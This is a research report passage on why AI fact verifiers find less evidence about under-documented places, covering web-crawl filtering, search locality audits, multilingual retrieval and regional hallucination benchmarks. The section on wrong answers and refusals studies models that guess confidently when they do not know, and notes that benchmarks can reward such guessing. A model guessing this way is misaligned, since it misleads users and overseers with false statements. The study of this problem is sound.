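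Publishers can also ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in a robots.txt file. Many did so after OpenAI announced its crawler GPTBot in August 2023 and Google announced a similar opt-out in September. Some blocked Common Crawl's crawler as well. Lazzaroni and colleagues found a noticeable drop in the news archive's monthly volume from around mid-2023, and think the blocks may be the cause. The blocks can't fully explain the decline in news archives, because Media Cloud's volume has been falling since 2022. Bermejo and colleagues suggest that publishers are also dropping their feeds.

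A publisher that blocks training crawlers may still let a verifier read its pages. OpenAI, for example, uses one crawler to collect training data and another for search, and a publisher can block the first while allowing the second. The drop in Common Crawl's archive therefore shows which sources future models will learn less from, but it is only a rough guide to what a verifier can look up today.

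Licensing deals give paying companies access to some of the missing text. OpenAI signed agreements with the Associated Press in 2023 and with the Financial Times and News Corp in 2024. These deals favour large publishers, because one negotiation with News Corp yields more stories than a hundred with small weeklies. They also mean that two verifiers with different licences can search for the same claim on the same day and find different evidence.

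State media are likely to remain free when commercial newspapers add paywalls, since governments generally want people to read them. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) assembled 118 million state media articles in 114 languages. Some of these outlets are editorially independent, while governments control others. Where a controlled outlet is the only readable source, a verifier can confirm that a minister opened a hospital but may find no reports that the hospital lacks doctors.

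### How Common Crawl collects pages

Common Crawl's general archive is far bigger than its news archive and is the main raw material for web corpora, the collections of text that developers train language models on. Web corpora affect verification because a model's parametric knowledge comes from them, and a verifier such as EAVer doesn't search when the model is already confident. They also matter because some verifiers search a fixed corpus instead of the live web.

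The archive contains over 300 billion pages and grows by 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). English usually accounts for nearly half of a month's pages. Portuguese, the world's fifth most spoken language, accounts for about 2%. The crawler doesn't log in to anything, so it misses much of social media.

Each month's Common Crawl is a sample of the web that gives priority to domains that are well connected to others by links. A municipal website that nobody links to may have only a few pages in the archive, or none. Paris et al. (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, point out that later filtering can't recover a page that the crawler never fetched. They list C4, The Pile and FineWeb among the well-known corpora built on Common Crawl, so a page missing from the crawl will usually be missing from the web text in these corpora too.

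### What filtering removes

Developers then discard much of what the crawler did fetch. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) used a tool that keeps only a page's main text, and got about 45 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per crawl instead of 100 billion. Removing near-duplicates cut 40% of the pages. They then tried published quality rules from two other training corpora. The MassiveWeb rules removed about 20% of the documents, and the C4 rules removed about 43%. Deduplication and filtering together therefore leave roughly a third to a half of the pages, depending on the rules.

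Most of the text these rules remove is no loss, but the rules are based on a page's form rather than its value as evidence. They use features such as length, the ratio of punctuation to other characters, and the number of common words like "the" and "of". A municipal page that lists only the names and dates of every mayor since 1950 has few common words and no sentences, so it could well be removed, even though it would confirm when Mamani took office.

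For many languages, very little ordinary web text remains after filtering. *FineWeb2* (2025) is a filtered version of Common Crawl with separate document sets for 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70% of these sets, more than half of the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly Bible sites. A model can learn a language's grammar from scripture, but it can't learn local facts such as who runs the district hospital.

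Domain endings show a similar pattern. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports that in many languages the most common country ending belongs to the country where most speakers live, which suggests that much of the text is local. Many African languages have no significant share of text from domains with country endings, apart from oddities like Iceland's ".is", which probably appears because of bible.is, a site on FineWeb2's list of Bible domains.

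Domain endings can't locate most sites. In the news archive, they were enough to identify the country of 32,261 domains, or 31%. Other clues brought the total to 58%, leaving 42% with no known country.

### Audits of where datasets come from

Besides raw web text, developers need smaller datasets for training and testing, such as questions with known answers or claims with verified labels. Without labelled claims about Chad, nobody can measure how a verifier performs on Chad.

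*AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) records which countries such datasets represent. A search of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research papers on language technology, found 13,462 papers that contributed a dataset. Of 197 countries, 39 had no dataset explicitly about them and 121 had ten or fewer. The United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and Germany accounted for 36.4% of the links between datasets and countries.

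The team could explicitly attribute a country to only 2,447 of the records, or 18.2%. When they also accepted indirect evidence, such as a regional dialect, the share rose to 26.0% and the number of countries without a dataset fell from 39 to 29. The remaining 74% of records could include datasets about some of those 29 countries, but probably not many, because 70.7% of the records without an explicit country include English and a dataset about a small country is more likely to name it.

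The project's second collection gives a better reason for caution. Contributors from several countries also searched other places, including code repositories and regional collections, and found datasets explicitly about 192 of the 197 countries. So most of the 39 countries do have at least one dataset somewhere, but a developer would not find one through the field's main archive.

Many datasets about poorer countries are also produced without local institutions. Local institutions helped produce 75% of the datasets about China and 60% of those about the United States, compared with 22% for Nigeria and 11% for Egypt. Foreign researchers are less likely to know, for example, that a label is wrong because a district changed its name.

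The Data Provenance Initiative, a group that traces the origins of AI training data, has audited text, speech and video datasets. According to a summary of the results by Almeida and colleagues, data from South America makes up less than 0.2% on average, and the share doesn't seem to be improving. This figure is based on where data originates, so a dataset about Bolivia from a laboratory in California wouldn't count toward it. Almeida and colleagues also don't mention how much of the audited data had no known origin, so this gap can't be compared with the 74% in AtlasNLP.

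### Records that never reach the open web

Some of the best evidence about a place is in official or scholarly records that web crawlers don't collect. A health ministry may keep a register of clinics with their opening dates but publish only national totals. The register would show whether Mamani's clinic was the town's first, which can't be determined from the totals.

Other records are online in a form that search can't use. A government gazette may announce the mayor's appointment, but if an office has scanned it as a picture, the page contains no searchable words until software converts the image to text. The conversion makes mistakes, a limit that Bermejo and colleagues also note in scanned newspaper archives. Names are affected most, because a dictionary can correct "mayer" to "mayor" but can't show whether "Mamami" is an error. Court rulings can be even harder to reach. A local court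 may have the only full account of a disputed election and keep it on paper or in a database that requires a case number.

African research journals are a partial exception, because work to collect them has begun. *Africa-Papers* (Owusu, 2026) gathers 74,606 papers from 944 open-access journals in 31 African countries. Agricultural reports, preprints and international journals bring the collection to 844,807 papers. Only 2,595 of these, or 0.3%, are about law and governance, so the collection will be of little help with claims about customary land rights. Owusu also states that African scholarship makes up less than 0.5% of the text used to train language models, but the paper doesn't show how the figure was measured.

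None of the 944 journals come from the other 23 African countries, although papers by researchers there can enter the collection through its other sources. The directory of open-access journals that Owusu used excludes journals that charge for access or appear only in print, whatever their quality.

### Do the gaps coincide?

If a verifier finds nothing on Wikipedia, how much does it gain by searching the news as well? That depends on whether the two sources miss the same claims. Suppose the first source covers a share $a$ of the true claims about a town and the second a share $b$. The share that neither covers is

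$$m = (1-a)(1-b) + \varphi\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

where $\varphi$ is the correlation between a claim's being in one source and its being in the other. Say each source covers 30% of the claims. If they are independent ($\varphi = 0$), together they cover 51%. With a correlation of 0.6 they cover 38%, and if they contain exactly the same claims they cover 30%, so the second search adds nothing.

None of these studies measures $\varphi$ for individual claims, and the closest evidence is about countries. *Two Tales of the World* (2016) compared GDELT with EventRegistry, another global news index, and found a correlation of 0.867 between their article counts by country, despite large differences in how many articles and outlets each indexed, as *Revealing the Hidden Patterns of News Photos* (2016) notes. Media Cloud and Common Crawl, the two news archives with language figures, share eight of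 their ten most common languages. Both find stories through feeds, so they would tend to miss the same outlets.

Captions in image datasets allow a rough comparison between Wikipedia and the wider web. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) found that the United States was the most frequently mentioned country in a Wikipedia-based set (14.6% of the captions that could be matched to a country) and in two large web-crawled sets (13.6% and 16.3%). But Iceland came first in another web-crawled set, probably because of a quirk in how it was collected. In *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026), sets with English captions over-represented the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada and under-represented African and South American countries, but Japan came first in Japanese captions. Searching in a second language may therefore add more than searching a second English source.

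These correlations are suggestive but not conclusive, because two archives could both have few articles about Chad and still cover different towns there. Using both would then help a good deal.

The way these sources are produced gives better reasons to expect their gaps to overlap. Under Wikipedia's notability rule, a place without a press will have few articles. For small languages, the web corpus consists largely of Wikipedia and the Bible, so Wikipedia's gaps carry over directly. Wealth matters too. Nwatu and colleagues found many more datasets about high-income countries, and a correlation of 0.65 between a country's number of universities and its number of datasets. A country with few universities probably also has fewer journals, Wikipedia editors and news sites.

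Sources that do cover a claim may not be independent either. If ten African news sites reprint one agency story that gets a mayor's name wrong, a verifier will find ten pages that agree. A Wikipedia editor may then cite one of them, adding an eleventh page with the same error. Outsiders already write much of Wikipedia's content about poorer regions, and *News about Global North considered Truthful!* (2025) warns that large news companies from the Global North could come to dominate the news in the Global South as well. A page counts as a second check only if its information was obtained independently, such as from a reporter who was present or an official record.

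Local outlets are the most likely to have one, and figures for African cities suggest how much they can add. Madrid-Morales and colleagues compared how often a country's own news sites mention each of its cities with how often sites elsewhere in Africa do. In Nigeria, where news production is concentrated in a few big cities, the correlation was 0.818, so domestic and foreign sites had a similar geographic focus. In South Africa, which has many local news sites, it was 0.274. Under that name, Gqeberha had 947 mentions on South African sites and none recorded on the foreign ones.

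## What search engines and AI search tools return about under-documented places

Even if the regional news story about Rosa Mamani's election is online and free to read, it can be lost at any of several steps before a verifier sees it. These losses hurt under-documented places most, even when search treats every page alike. If each page that confirms a claim has an independent 20% chance of reaching the verifier, the verifier will find evidence 89% of the time for a claim with ten such pages, but only 20% of the time for a claim with one.

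### From the page to the verifier

A search engine can return a local news story only if its crawler finds the page, and the crawler may miss a small-town paper that few sites link to. The search engine may then leave the page out of its index, the database it searches, if the page is very short or nearly identical to another. If the story is behind a paywall, the index may hold only a preview unless the publisher has a licensing deal that allows more. Microsoft (2026) announced such a deal with the Australian publisher Nine, under which its Copilot assistant can use the text of Nine's newspapers beyond the preview.

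The later steps are harder to observe. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, recorded them by repeatedly sending 651 questions about home internet in the United States to GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model whose search tool reports its queries and the pages it finds. The model turned each question into about four queries, which kept only 43% of the question's words. Between two runs on the same day, the queries overlapped by 2.7% and the cited pages by 15%. When only one page supports a claim, the wording of a query can decide the verdict. For example, a search for "mayor" may miss a Spanish story that calls Mamani "alcaldesa".

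The search tool then ranks what it finds, and its ranking has little in common with Google's. Of the pages it retrieved, 97% were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries. Searching Google for a claim is therefore a poor way to find out what a verifier saw.

On average the model consulted 26 pages per question and cited 3. It cited 44% of the pages that the tool ranked first, but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. Position alone explains part of this gap. Chen and Koudas showed the model eight sources in varying order, and it cited the same source in 60% of its answers when that source came first and in 43% when it came last. A small Gemini model showed no such effect. Familiarity also mattered for GPT-5.4 nano. At equal rank, websites that it could name without searching had 1.6 times the odds of being cited. A regional story ranked 15th is therefore unlikely to be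 cited, and a verifier that opens only the top three results, as EAVer did in training, would never open it.

These figures come from commercial questions and small models, and they concern citations in answers rather than verdicts on claims. But the study's second set of questions, about little-known software vendors, is closer to questions about an under-documented town. The odds that an answer named one of these vendors were about 40 times higher when an outside page the model cited also named it, compared with about 4 times higher for the big internet providers. The model could name a famous company from memory, but rarely named an obscure one unless the search had found a page about it.

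### How local search results are

In *Digital Hegemonies*, Graham (2017) summarizes a study in which he, Andrea Ballatore and Shilad Sen searched Google for the world's capital cities and recorded where the first-page results came from. Domestic sites supplied most of the results in only eight African countries. American sites supplied more than half of them for 61 countries. The results for Accra on Google's Ghanaian site came from six countries, five of them in what Graham calls the Global North.

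The number and impact of a country's scientific publications predicted local results better than wealth or internet access did. The researchers used this measure as a stand-in for the country's publishing industry. Graham also points to Google's practice of ranking pages with many incoming links higher, since a site that few people have found will attract few links. Capitals interest foreigners more than small towns do, so the shares of local results may not hold for towns. A search about Mamani's town might return mostly local pages because nobody else has written about it.

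Searching in the local language usually returns more local websites. *Search Engines as "Globalizing Machines"* (Kravets, 2024) describes a study of Google image searches about COVID-19. In Italy, local websites made up 11% of the results for English queries and 93% for Italian queries. The benefit is probably smaller where many countries share a language. In an older test that the paper also describes, Google regularly returned sites from Spain to users in Latin America for a Spanish query, but never returned Latin American sites to users in Spain.

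Even domestic sources are not always local. In an American audit reported by Gizmodo Australia, Google's top result was a national outlet 74% of the time, in counties with many local papers as well as in counties with none.

Evidence on AI search tools is newer and more limited. Timothy Koskie examined 434 news summaries that Copilot wrote for an Australian user, and about a fifth of them linked to Australian media, according to the University of Sydney's *AI sidelines Australian journalism, new study finds* (2026). The prompts may partly explain the low share, because the seven used in the study asked for things like the day's top global stories, which Australian papers have no special advantage in covering. The data also date from 2024, according to Birmingham's *AI platforms favour global media over Australian outlets, Sydney Uni study finds* (2026).

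### The Latin America audit

*Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a much larger audit, gave search engines and AI tools the same questions about events in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, El Salvador, Haiti, Mexico, Peru and Venezuela. It drew events dated between 29 April and 29 May 2025 from GDELT, the news index. For each country, it used the 200 events with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest, leaving out any with fewer than five mentions. After the removal of events that didn't properly belong to the country, 1,901 remained.

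GPT-4o mini turned each headline into a question and translated it into Portuguese for Brazil, French for Haiti and Spanish for the rest. The researchers then put the questions to Google, Bing and Yahoo, and to four language models with web search: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 3 and Perplexity Sonar. They varied the language and the user's location to represent four types of user:

| User type | Location | Language of the question |
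|---|---|---|
| Local | Country of the event | Local language |
| Tourist | Country of the event | English |
| Diaspora | United States | Local language |
| Foreigner | United States | English |

They made 49,207 requests, which returned pages from 8,834 domains. They kept the first ten results from each search engine and analyzed only news sites. They identified each site's country from domain endings, registration records and traffic data, and classified the 500 most frequent news sites by hand.

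They calculated two measures for each system and user type. The effective number of outlets, $N$, shows how varied the sources are across responses, and the domestic share, $D$, shows how many come from the country of the event:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{m_{ij}}{k_i k_j} \qquad N = \frac{n(n-1)}{2\sum_{i<j} p_{ij}} \qquad D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \frac{d_i}{k_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses with at least one news outlet. Response $i$ contains $k_i$ outlets, of which $d_i$ are domestic, and it shares $m_{ij}$ outlets with response $j$. $p_{ij}$ is the probability that an outlet picked at random from response $i$ matches one picked at random from response $j$. $N$ is 1 divided by the average of $p_{ij}$ over all pairs of responses. A system that drew evenly from 100 outlets would have an $N$ of 100.

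Suppose a system answers three questions about Peru. It returns Reuters and *El Comercio* for the first, Reuters and *La República* for the second, and only Reuters for the third. If we pick one outlet at random from each of two responses, the probability that they match is 1/4 for the first and second responses and 1/2 for each of the other two pairs. The average is 5/12, so $N$ is 2.4. Three outlets appear, but the responses overlap as much as if the system drew evenly from 2.4 outlets. The domestic shares of the three responses are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so the average, $D$, is 33%.

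In the audit, 41.3% of the news that search engines returned to local users was domestic. The share was lower for each of the four models, by 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points, or roughly 30% to 38% domestic news. The table shows these differences and the effective number of outlets for events within one country.

| System | Domestic share compared with the average search engine, local users | Effective outlets, local users | Effective outlets, foreigners |
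|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −3.6 points | 16 | 12 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −9.2 points | 29 | 33 |
| Grok 3 | −9.5 points | 42 | 45 |
| Perplexity Sonar | −11.6 points | 18 | 35 |
| Google | | 24 | 80 |
| Bing | | 54 | 87 |
| Yahoo | | 45 | 83 |

Only Brazil and Argentina had a domestic news share above 50% on every system. Countries with fewer websites registered under their own domain ending generally had a lower share.

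The choice of search engine could matter more than the choice between a search engine and a model. In Peru, Google's share of domestic news differed from Bing's and Yahoo's by more than 20 points. Google also had the lowest share of the three engines for every user type. When the models were compared with Google alone, GPT-4o mini's shortfall for local users was no longer statistically significant, though the other models' shortfalls were. The models had no consistent effect for the other user types. GPT-4o mini gave tourists 5.9 points more domestic news than the average search engine did, while Grok 3 gave them 7.6 points less.

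### How far the audit's results carry

The audit's most obvious weakness is its models. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were small models even in 2024, and Grok 3 dates from early 2025. A current agent that runs dozens of searches might find more domestic outlets, or it might return to the same famous ones more often. The models also ran with different search settings, but this may not matter much. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that changing one such setting, the amount of search context, hardly affected how many links GPT-based models retrieved or how popular the sites were.

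GPT-4o mini's results are not quite comparable with the rest, because Kerche's team had only the pages it cited, while for the other models they could count every page retrieved. Models don't cite at random, so GPT-4o mini's low $N$ could come from its search, from its choice among the results, or from both. The shorter list doesn't by itself lower $N$ or $D$, since a random selection of the retrieved pages would leave both about the same on average.

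The finding on diversity is also less clear than the one on domestic news. For questions in English about a single country, every model drew on fewer effective outlets than every search engine, but for local users, Grok 3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku drew on more than Google did. A low effective number of outlets ($N$) also does not necessarily mean poor local coverage. A system that answered every question about a small country from its three newspapers would have a domestic share of 100% and an $N$ of about 3.

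Some of the questions had little to do with the country they were filed under. The paper's examples include one about a hostage release by Hamas, filed under Brazil, and one about weekend events in the Quad Cities, an area of the American Midwest, filed under Mexico. Foreign outlets are the natural source for both, so the ideal share of domestic sources was well below 100%. The comparison between systems is still fair because they all received the same questions.

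For a place like Mamani's town, the audit probably understates the problem. Every event in the audit had at least five mentions in GDELT, but the opening of a small clinic might have none. The audit also counts a newspaper in the capital as domestic, however far it is from the event.

Most importantly, Kerche and colleagues measured where the sources came from but not whether the answers were right. A verifier can confirm the result of a presidential election from a foreign news agency report as well as from a local one, but it has no evidence for checking claims about Mamani without the only local source.

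### When foreign sources are better

Where a government controls the press, foreign outlets may be more reliable than domestic ones. Kravets studied Google results in Belarus around the presential election of August 2020. Alexander Lukashenko officially won with 80% of the vote, and mass protests followed. For four months, Kravets ran 42 queries a day about the election and the candidates, half in Russian and half in Belarusian, and collected 50,400 results. Foreign sites supplied 63% of the results for Russian queries and 54% for Belarusian ones.

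Those are poor results by the audit's measure. But Belarusian state media supplied only 0.2% of the results about opposition candidates, apparently because they barely covered those candidates, while Western broadcasters supplied 34%. A verifier limited to state media would have found almost nothing about Lukashenko's opponents.

Foreign sources are not always safe, however. Sites tied to Russia's ruling elites, who backed Lukashenko, supplied 23% of the results for Russian-language queries and about 4% for Belarusian-language ones. The language of a query can therefore change the political leaning of the evidence as well as its origin. Kravets judged each site's leaning by who owned or funded it and did not analyse the content of its articles.

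The results also included independent Belarusian sites, which supplied 38% of those about opposition candidates, more than Western broadcasters did. Country labels can mislead. Kravets classified the Belarusian edition of the Russian newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* as Russian state-affiliated, but its address ends in ".by", so a method that starts with domain endings would count it as domestic. A verifier needs to know who controls a source and how it got its information, and the source's nationality is only a rough guide to either.

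### Finding pages in other languages

When the only good page is in a different language from the query, the verifier's retriever, the component that selects and ranks documents, has to match the two. *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems* (2025) introduced a way to measure how well retrievers do this, which is to translate a document into the query's language and see how far it rises in the ranking. If it rises from 40th to 5th place, the retriever had ranked the original lower because of its language.

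Using this method, *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) found that retrievers generally favoured documents in the query's language, but English documents scored near the maximum. Matches between related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese remained fairly strong, while those among Korean, Japanese and Chinese were weaker.

Retrievers that favour pages in the query's language can help, but only when the same information exists in more than one language. In tests for *MLAIRE* (2026), models answered more accurately when they read a passage in the language of the question than in English. If the only story about the clinic is in Spanish, a retriever that favours English pages for an English query will rank the only relevant page lower.

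*Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how AI search performs when the evidence is in languages other than English. The study used 830 difficult English questions with a fixed collection of documents, and translated the supporting documents into other languages, including Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. The best combination of model and retriever, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, answered 65% of the questions correctly with the original English documents. When each question's evidence was all in one assigned language, usually not English, it answered 42% correctly. The share of the evidence it retrieved fell from 73% to 54%, although it searched more often. With a retriever that matches keywords, the share fell from 51% to 19%.

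The translations included proper names, which may make the test harder than real life, because a Spanish page would spell Mamani's name the same way an English query does.

Current models can write queries in many languages, but they often fail to choose the right languages for a search. *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu et al., 2026) tested ten recent models on 200 puzzles designed to require searching in at least two languages. The answer to one puzzle is the town of Čelinac, and the clues lead through a church whose name appears in Wikidata only in French and a person whose name appears there only in Serbian. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 70% of the puzzles, and the weakest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, solved 34%.

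In 66% of the failures that the researchers could classify, the model did not try all the languages it needed. It stopped after some of the right ones in 38% of the classified failures, tried a language that didn't help in 22%, and stayed in the language of the question or fell back on English in only 6%.

A claim about Mamani should be easier to check than these puzzles are to solve, because it includes names of people and places, which the puzzles hide. But the models had up to six hours and 1,000 rounds of searching and reading for each puzzle. A verifier like EAVer, which makes three searches per answer, has little room to try a second language.

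### Reading several languages at once

Once the model has the right pages, it still has to combine them. Liu, Trenous and colleagues (2025) tested this in *XRAG* with news from the second half of 2024. Each question needed facts from two articles, and the researchers added six others on related topics as distractions. In one version, half the articles were in English and half in the language of the question, which was German, Spanish, Chinese or Arabic.

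GPT-4o, the best of the five models, answered 57.6% of these questions correctly, and 61.6% when the researchers put everything into English. Translating only the question raised the score to 58.3%, and translating the two useful articles as well raised it to 61.2%. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in reasoning across articles in two languages, and a small part in writing in another language. With 300 questions per language, a gap of a few points for any one language could be chance, but GPT-4o lost over 7 points in Arabic.

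All five models are from 2024. Newer ones still show a gap, but they lose more accuracy when they have to find the documents themselves. When Lu and colleagues supplied all the evidence directly, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B answered 95% of the questions correctly with the English documents and 85% with each question's evidence in its assigned language. When it had to search, those figures fell to 38% and 15%.

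A document's language also affects whether models cite it. Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, gave six open-weight models a set of English documents and an English statement based on one of them, then translated only that document. The models' accuracy in citing it fell by an average of 8 points when it was in Spanish and 24 points when it was in Swahili. Translation quality didn't explain the drop. In a second test, with one relevant and one irrelevant document, the models cited the irrelevant one more often when it was in English and the relevant one wasn't.

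This preference is most dangerous when documents disagree. *Not All Languages are Equal* (2024) gave models conflicting answers in different languages and found that they mostly favoured the English one, although GPT-4o sometimes favoured the language of the question even more. When the question is in English, both tendencies favour the English answer. If the regional story in Spanish names Mamani as mayor and an outdated English page names her predecessor, a verifier with these preferences would tend to believe the outdated page.

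## Hallucination rates by region, with and without sources

If a verifier learned in training who runs Mamani's town, it has a reason to distrust an outdated page; otherwise it has to rely on the page. What a model has learned about a place also affects the answers that need checking, and verifiers like EAVer rely on that knowledge whenever they skip a search. Researchers measure this knowledge by asking models questions without documents, and a few then supply a document and ask again.

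### What models know without looking anything up

In 2024 Moayeri and colleagues published WorldBench, which tests language models' recall of World Bank statistics for each country. According to the summary in *BRoverbs* (2025), error rates were notably higher for lower-income countries, particularly in Sub-Saharan Africa.

Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *WildHallucinations*, looked at individual subjects instead of countries. They asked 15 models to write about 7,919 people, places and other subjects that users had brought up in chatbot conversations. The models consistently hallucinated more about the half that had no Wikipedia page. The researchers detected hallucinations by automatically checking each text against material from a web search. This method may have wrongly rejected more true statements about subjects without a Wikipedia page, so the real gap could be smaller than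 the measured one.

Questions with known answers avoid this problem. *TiEBe* (2025) has more than 23,000 such questions about events in 23 regions over ten years. Models recalled more about regions with higher GDP, higher human development and more years of schooling. The events come from Wikipedia's retrospective pages, so the benchmark leaves out the worst-documented regions, where these pages are missing or list too few events.

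Wealth explains only part of the difference between countries. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) compared models' predictions with survey results. The predictions were more accurate for richer and better-connected countries, but GDP per capita accounted for only 11% to 27% of the variation in error, depending on the model, and internet access for 8% to 24%.

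The newest of these tests, *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), is harder. It has 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items, such as the American college teams that went undefeated between 2000 and 2024. The F1 score balances the share of a model's items that are right against the share of the correct items that it found. Of the models that answered without a reasoning step, GPT-5.4 did best, with 36.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which always reasons first, scored 60.7%. Models released since then would probably score higher.

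The models did best on questions about South America and North America and worst on those about Africa and Asia. Wealth alone would not predict South America's high position. The question writers chose popular subjects, and 78% of the questions concern North America, so the few South American ones may be about things famous everywhere. The African questions also concern fairly well-known subjects, each with a table on Wikipedia, so scores on questions about a small African town would presumably be much lower.

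ListQA also shows that every model performed worse on facts tied to a particular period than on facts that never change. This weakness matters for claims about mayors, which can go out of date at the next election.

### Six cities on a map

*Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), from Tsinghua University, tests knowledge that is much more local. Its benchmark has 2,100 multiple-choice questions per city, built from places and roads in OpenStreetMap and Foursquare, two open collections of map data. Some questions ask which of several places exists, with an invented café among the options. Others ask how places relate, such as which roads cross, or about attributes such as the length of a road.

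They began with Beijing, London and New York, then added Cairo, Kabul and Sucre, in Bolivia, as under-represented cities. They concluded that models hallucinate more in under-represented places. The table averages their results for the seven models they tested on all six cities.

| City | All questions | Random guessing, all questions | Which places exist | How places relate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
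| New York | 46% | 34% | 50% | 41% |
| Sucre | 42% | 35% | 48% | 35% |
| Beijing | 42% | 36% | 41% | 40% |
| Kabul | 41% | 34% | 47% | 34% |
| Cairo | 40% | 37% | 45% | 35% |
| London | 40% | 37% | 42% | 37% |

Only New York stands out among the six cities, and London has the lowest average, although it is far richer and better documented than Kabul. The conclusion holds for questions about how places relate, where all three added cities score below both London and random guessing. But on questions about which places exist, the same three score higher than both London and Beijing.

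Differences in map coverage may explain this odd result. Volunteers have mapped nearly every pub in London, while a mapped place in Kabul is more likely to be a landmark. If so, the questions about Kabul are easier because fewer of its places are mapped. The same selection affects any benchmark that draws its questions from existing data, because it can't include a question about a clinic that no source mentions.

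### Wrong answers and refusals

A model that doesn't know who the mayor is can name the wrong person or say that it doesn't know. Most of these benchmarks score both responses the same way. ListQA, for example, gives no credit for declining to answer. The difference matters for oversight because only the wrong name can mislead a user.

If a model answers a share $p$ of the questions about a country correctly, and guesses on a share $g$ of the rest, the share of wrong answers is

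$$h = (1-p)\,g$$

Current models differ widely in $g$. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. A month earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, it reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

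Suppose a model knows 80% of the answers for one country and 40% for another. At a guessing rate of 59%, it answers 12% of the questions about the first country and 35% of those about the second incorrectly. At a rate of 4%, those figures fall to 0.8% and 2.4%. The gap in knowledge is the same in both cases, but the lower guessing rate leads to far fewer false statements.

This calculation assumes that a model guesses equally often about every country, but there is little evidence on whether that is true. Hung (2026), in *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance*, asked Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, for eight AI statistics about each of 213 countries and territories. The model responded that it didn't know in 44.0% of its answers, gave a number in 11.4%, and in most of the rest discussed the topic without answering the question. Of the 30 places with the most refusals, ten are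 in Sub-Saharan Africa and none is in Western Europe or East Asia.

Hung calls the share of answers that gave a number the "knowledge rate" but did not check whether the numbers were right. They could hardly have been right except by luck, because the questions asked for 2025 values and the model was released in April 2024. The rate is better understood as how often the model guessed. Angola is among the 30 places with the most refusals and also among the 20 with the most numerical answers, so the model did not refuse consistently within one country.

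Benchmarks can also discourage caution. When Wang and colleagues added the option "Cannot Determine" to their city questions, models that used it often fell in the ranking. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39% on Beijing without the option and 18% with it. Training a model to do well on such a test would teach it to guess.

### The same claims in eleven languages

*Poly-FEVER* (Zhang, Anjum and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models are less accurate in languages with less text on the web. Models had to label 77,973 claims true or false. The team took the claims from three English fact-checking collections and used Google's translation service to translate them into ten other languages. They also searched Google for claims in each language and counted the results.

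English and Chinese had many results and high accuracy, while Amharic had few results and low accuracy, which the paper takes as evidence that scarce data causes errors. But Georgian also had few results, and GPT-3.5 judged 57% of the Georgian claims correctly, compared with 45% of the Arabic ones. Guessing would get about 50%. Rewording the prompt raised accuracy in Arabic to 61%, so the low score had more to do with the instructions than with the Arabic web.

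Search counts are a crude measure here because a machine-translated sentence may have few matches even in a language with plenty of pages on the subject. The claims are also the same in every language, so the test measures the effect of the language a claim is written in, not the place it is about.

The team then gave GPT-3.5 five Wikipedia passages for each claim. They report that retrieval helped Arabic most, with a gain of 10 points over the original prompt. But the prompt with passages also included the claim's topic. Compared with giving the topic alone, adding the passages lowered accuracy in all 11 languages, by 1 to 6 points. The likely cause is the retriever, an older one trained on English questions. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date, but the result suggests that poor retrieval can be worse than none.

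Regional gaps also appear when models judge claims instead of recalling facts. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) found that every model tested did better on statements from the Global North than on those from the Global South.

### Bloomberg's test on 2,135 companies

In *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, Bloomberg researchers Havaldar and Santus (2026) tested whether giving a model the right page closes the gap when it knows less about Ghana than about the United States. They collected 2,135 companies from 15 stock indexes, including 498 from the American S&P 500 and 33 from Ghana's index. They took each company's headquarters, founding year, industry and key people from the fact box in its Wikipedia article.

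Each fact became two multiple-choice questions with four options. One names the company and asks for the fact, and the other gives the fact and asks for the company. The wrong options came from companies with similar descriptions. Six models answered the questions under four conditions:

- **No passage.** The model had to answer from parametric knowledge.
- **Correct passage.** The model saw the first paragraph of the company's Wikipedia article.
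- **Misleading passage.** The model saw another company's first paragraph with the names swapped. In the paper's example, Apple becomes a pharmaceutical company in New Brunswick, New Jersey.
- **Irrelevant passage.** The model saw the other company's paragraph under that company's own name.

An appendix describes the misleading passages differently, as the company's own paragraph with one fact changed. The Apple example fits only the first description, so that description probably matches the passages the models were given.

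Without a passage, every model was more accurate on large English-speaking markets than on small or less-represented ones. Havaldar and Santus grouped the indexes by this accuracy. On founding years, Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 22% in its weakest group and 76% in its strongest. GPT-5 scored 93% on founding years even in its weakest group, but its accuracy on headquarters ranged from about 80% in its weakest group to 99% in its strongest.

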